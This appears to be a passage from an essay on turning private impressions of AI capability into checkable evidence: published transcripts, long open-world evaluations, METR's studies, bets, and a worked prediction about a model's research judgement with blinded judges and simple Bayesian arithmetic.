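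In the same post, Willison quotes a complaint from another early user, Theo Browne, who had told Astra to make a new level for the video game *Outer Wilds*. Two hours later, it stopped with a question he couldn't answer, about which of two obscurely named files one of its sub-agents should write clips to. This example conveys much more than "it communicates badly" would have, and someone who has managed people might recognise the problem without ever having used an agent.

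Transcripts are the best way to share tacit knowledge about models. An experienced user may not be able to explain what good judgement looks like, but can point to where the model showed it in a transcript. Other users can then say whether they see it too. If ten of them independently mark the same moments, they are probably recognising something real.

However, few people would read a hundred hours of sessions, even if the work in them weren't private. AI can help read them, as it did when METR reviewed GPT-5's reasoning, but then readers have to trust another model. Willison's transcript is good evidence about that video, but it doesn't show how often Astra succeeds, because he chose which session to publish.

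### Long, realistic tasks

Evaluators can also run an open-world evaluation, in which they give an agent one long task under realistic conditions and describe in detail how it went. This resembles what heavy users do all day, except that the evaluators plan it in advance and report the result whatever it is. In a March 2026 example from METR's *Notes*, Nikola Jurkovic had Opus 4.6 rebuild two card games, *Slay the Spire* and *Balatro*, to run in a text-only terminal.

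A job like this can expose weaknesses that a benchmark misses. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, counts an agent's code as a success if it passes the tests. METR asked maintainers of the projects to review code that had passed, and found that they would have rejected roughly half of the solutions. A person who has to use the finished product would notice the same sort of flaws.

But long tasks are expensive, so evaluators usually run only one or two, which makes it easy to mislead people by accident. Evaluators should choose the job and define success before they start, and record how much the attempt cost and each time a person helped. They should also report abandoned runs, since an agent that succeeds on the fourth attempt is very different from one that succeeds on the first. With these rules, an open-world evaluation can show convincingly that an agent can do a job at least once. It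 still can't show how often the agent would succeed, and others may be unable to repeat it if the model or a website has changed.

In November, METR also tested models on work that requires judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations that models had designed, and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, who had argued in 2024 against trusting insiders' forecasts, welcomed the more creative tests but said that much more work was needed.

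### Predictions and bets

A prediction lets others test an impression without seeing the experience behind it. An employee who has used a secret model could predict that a public model will do a particular task by June. Willison wrote in January 2026 that the previous November's models felt like an "inflection point". Nobody can check that feeling, but on a podcast that month he also made predictions for one, three and six years ahead, which listeners can check as they fall due.

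A bet also tests whether people believe the probabilities they give. Suppose Anna puts up $45 on AGI arriving before 2030 and Ben puts up $55 against it, with the winner taking everything. At their probabilities of 70 and 20 per cent, each expects to gain $25 on average. If Anna refuses, she may not be as confident as she sounds, though she could also just dislike gambling or need the money more if AGI doesn't arrive.

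A bet on when AGI will arrive takes years to settle, and the people who made it learn little in the meantime. They would learn more from several short-term bets on things they disagree about, such as whether an agent will be able to edit one of Ben's reports by the summer. Employees of AI companies can't always take part, because a prediction about their company's next model might reveal confidential plans, and betting on inside information can be illegal. They could instead give a sealed forecast to an outside organisation, which would publish it after the model's release.

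### Turning "research judgement" into a prediction

Suppose an AI company employee says an unreleased model has research judgement, meaning it can tell which projects are worth doing, and she thinks this makes AGI much closer. Shumer's claim that a model showed something like judgement was hard to assess because he didn't say what would count against it. METR's evaluation-design task could help make her claim more precise.

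She would start by asking the model to propose 40 new tests of AI systems, each with a plan for running it. Researchers with at least two years' experience would write another 40 from the same background material as a comparison, because strict judges might reject most human proposals too. Someone would put all 80 into the same format, and judges from outside the company would choose the ones they would want to run, without knowing who wrote them.

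The full prediction might be: "By 30 June 2027, my company will have released a model whose proposals the judges find useful at least 80 per cent as often as the researchers'." If the judges find 20 of the human proposals useful, she is right only if they find at least 16 of the model's useful. She is also wrong if the company hasn't released a suitable model by the deadline, since otherwise she could postpone the test forever. She should agree to these terms before anyone sees a proposal, and the company shouldn't train the model on the judges' past decisions.

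Chance will affect whether the model passes, so it helps to calculate how much the result should change anyone's mind. If the judges tend to find half of the human proposals useful, a model exactly as good as the researchers would pass about 84 per cent of the time, and a model half as good would pass about 6 per cent of the time. Passing is therefore 14 times as likely for the better model. A sceptic who considers only these two possibilities, and gives a 30 per cent chance that the model is as good as the researchers, should raise that to 86 per cent if it passes and lower it to 7 per cent if it fails.

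These numbers assume that the proposals are independent of each other. If the model submits the same idea 40 times in different words, the judges are in effect assessing one proposal, and the result is much weaker evidence. The organisers could prevent this by assigning each proposal a different topic.

The employee might object that designing evaluations isn't what she meant. Perhaps the model impressed her by noticing that an experiment had gone wrong, or by abandoning a bad idea early. In that case she should choose a different task, such as finding which of 40 real experiments contain a serious mistake. If she can't think of any task on which the model's judgement would make a difference, it's hard to see how the model could speed up research.

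Any task she picks will leave out some of her evidence. She may have watched the model help with a project for months, which a one-day test cannot reproduce. A pass also wouldn't settle the argument about AGI, because a model could be good at choosing AI experiments and still be unable to run a shop or edit a report. But Ben could accept the result without trusting her, and they could then argue about whether better research judgement would soon lead to those other abilities.
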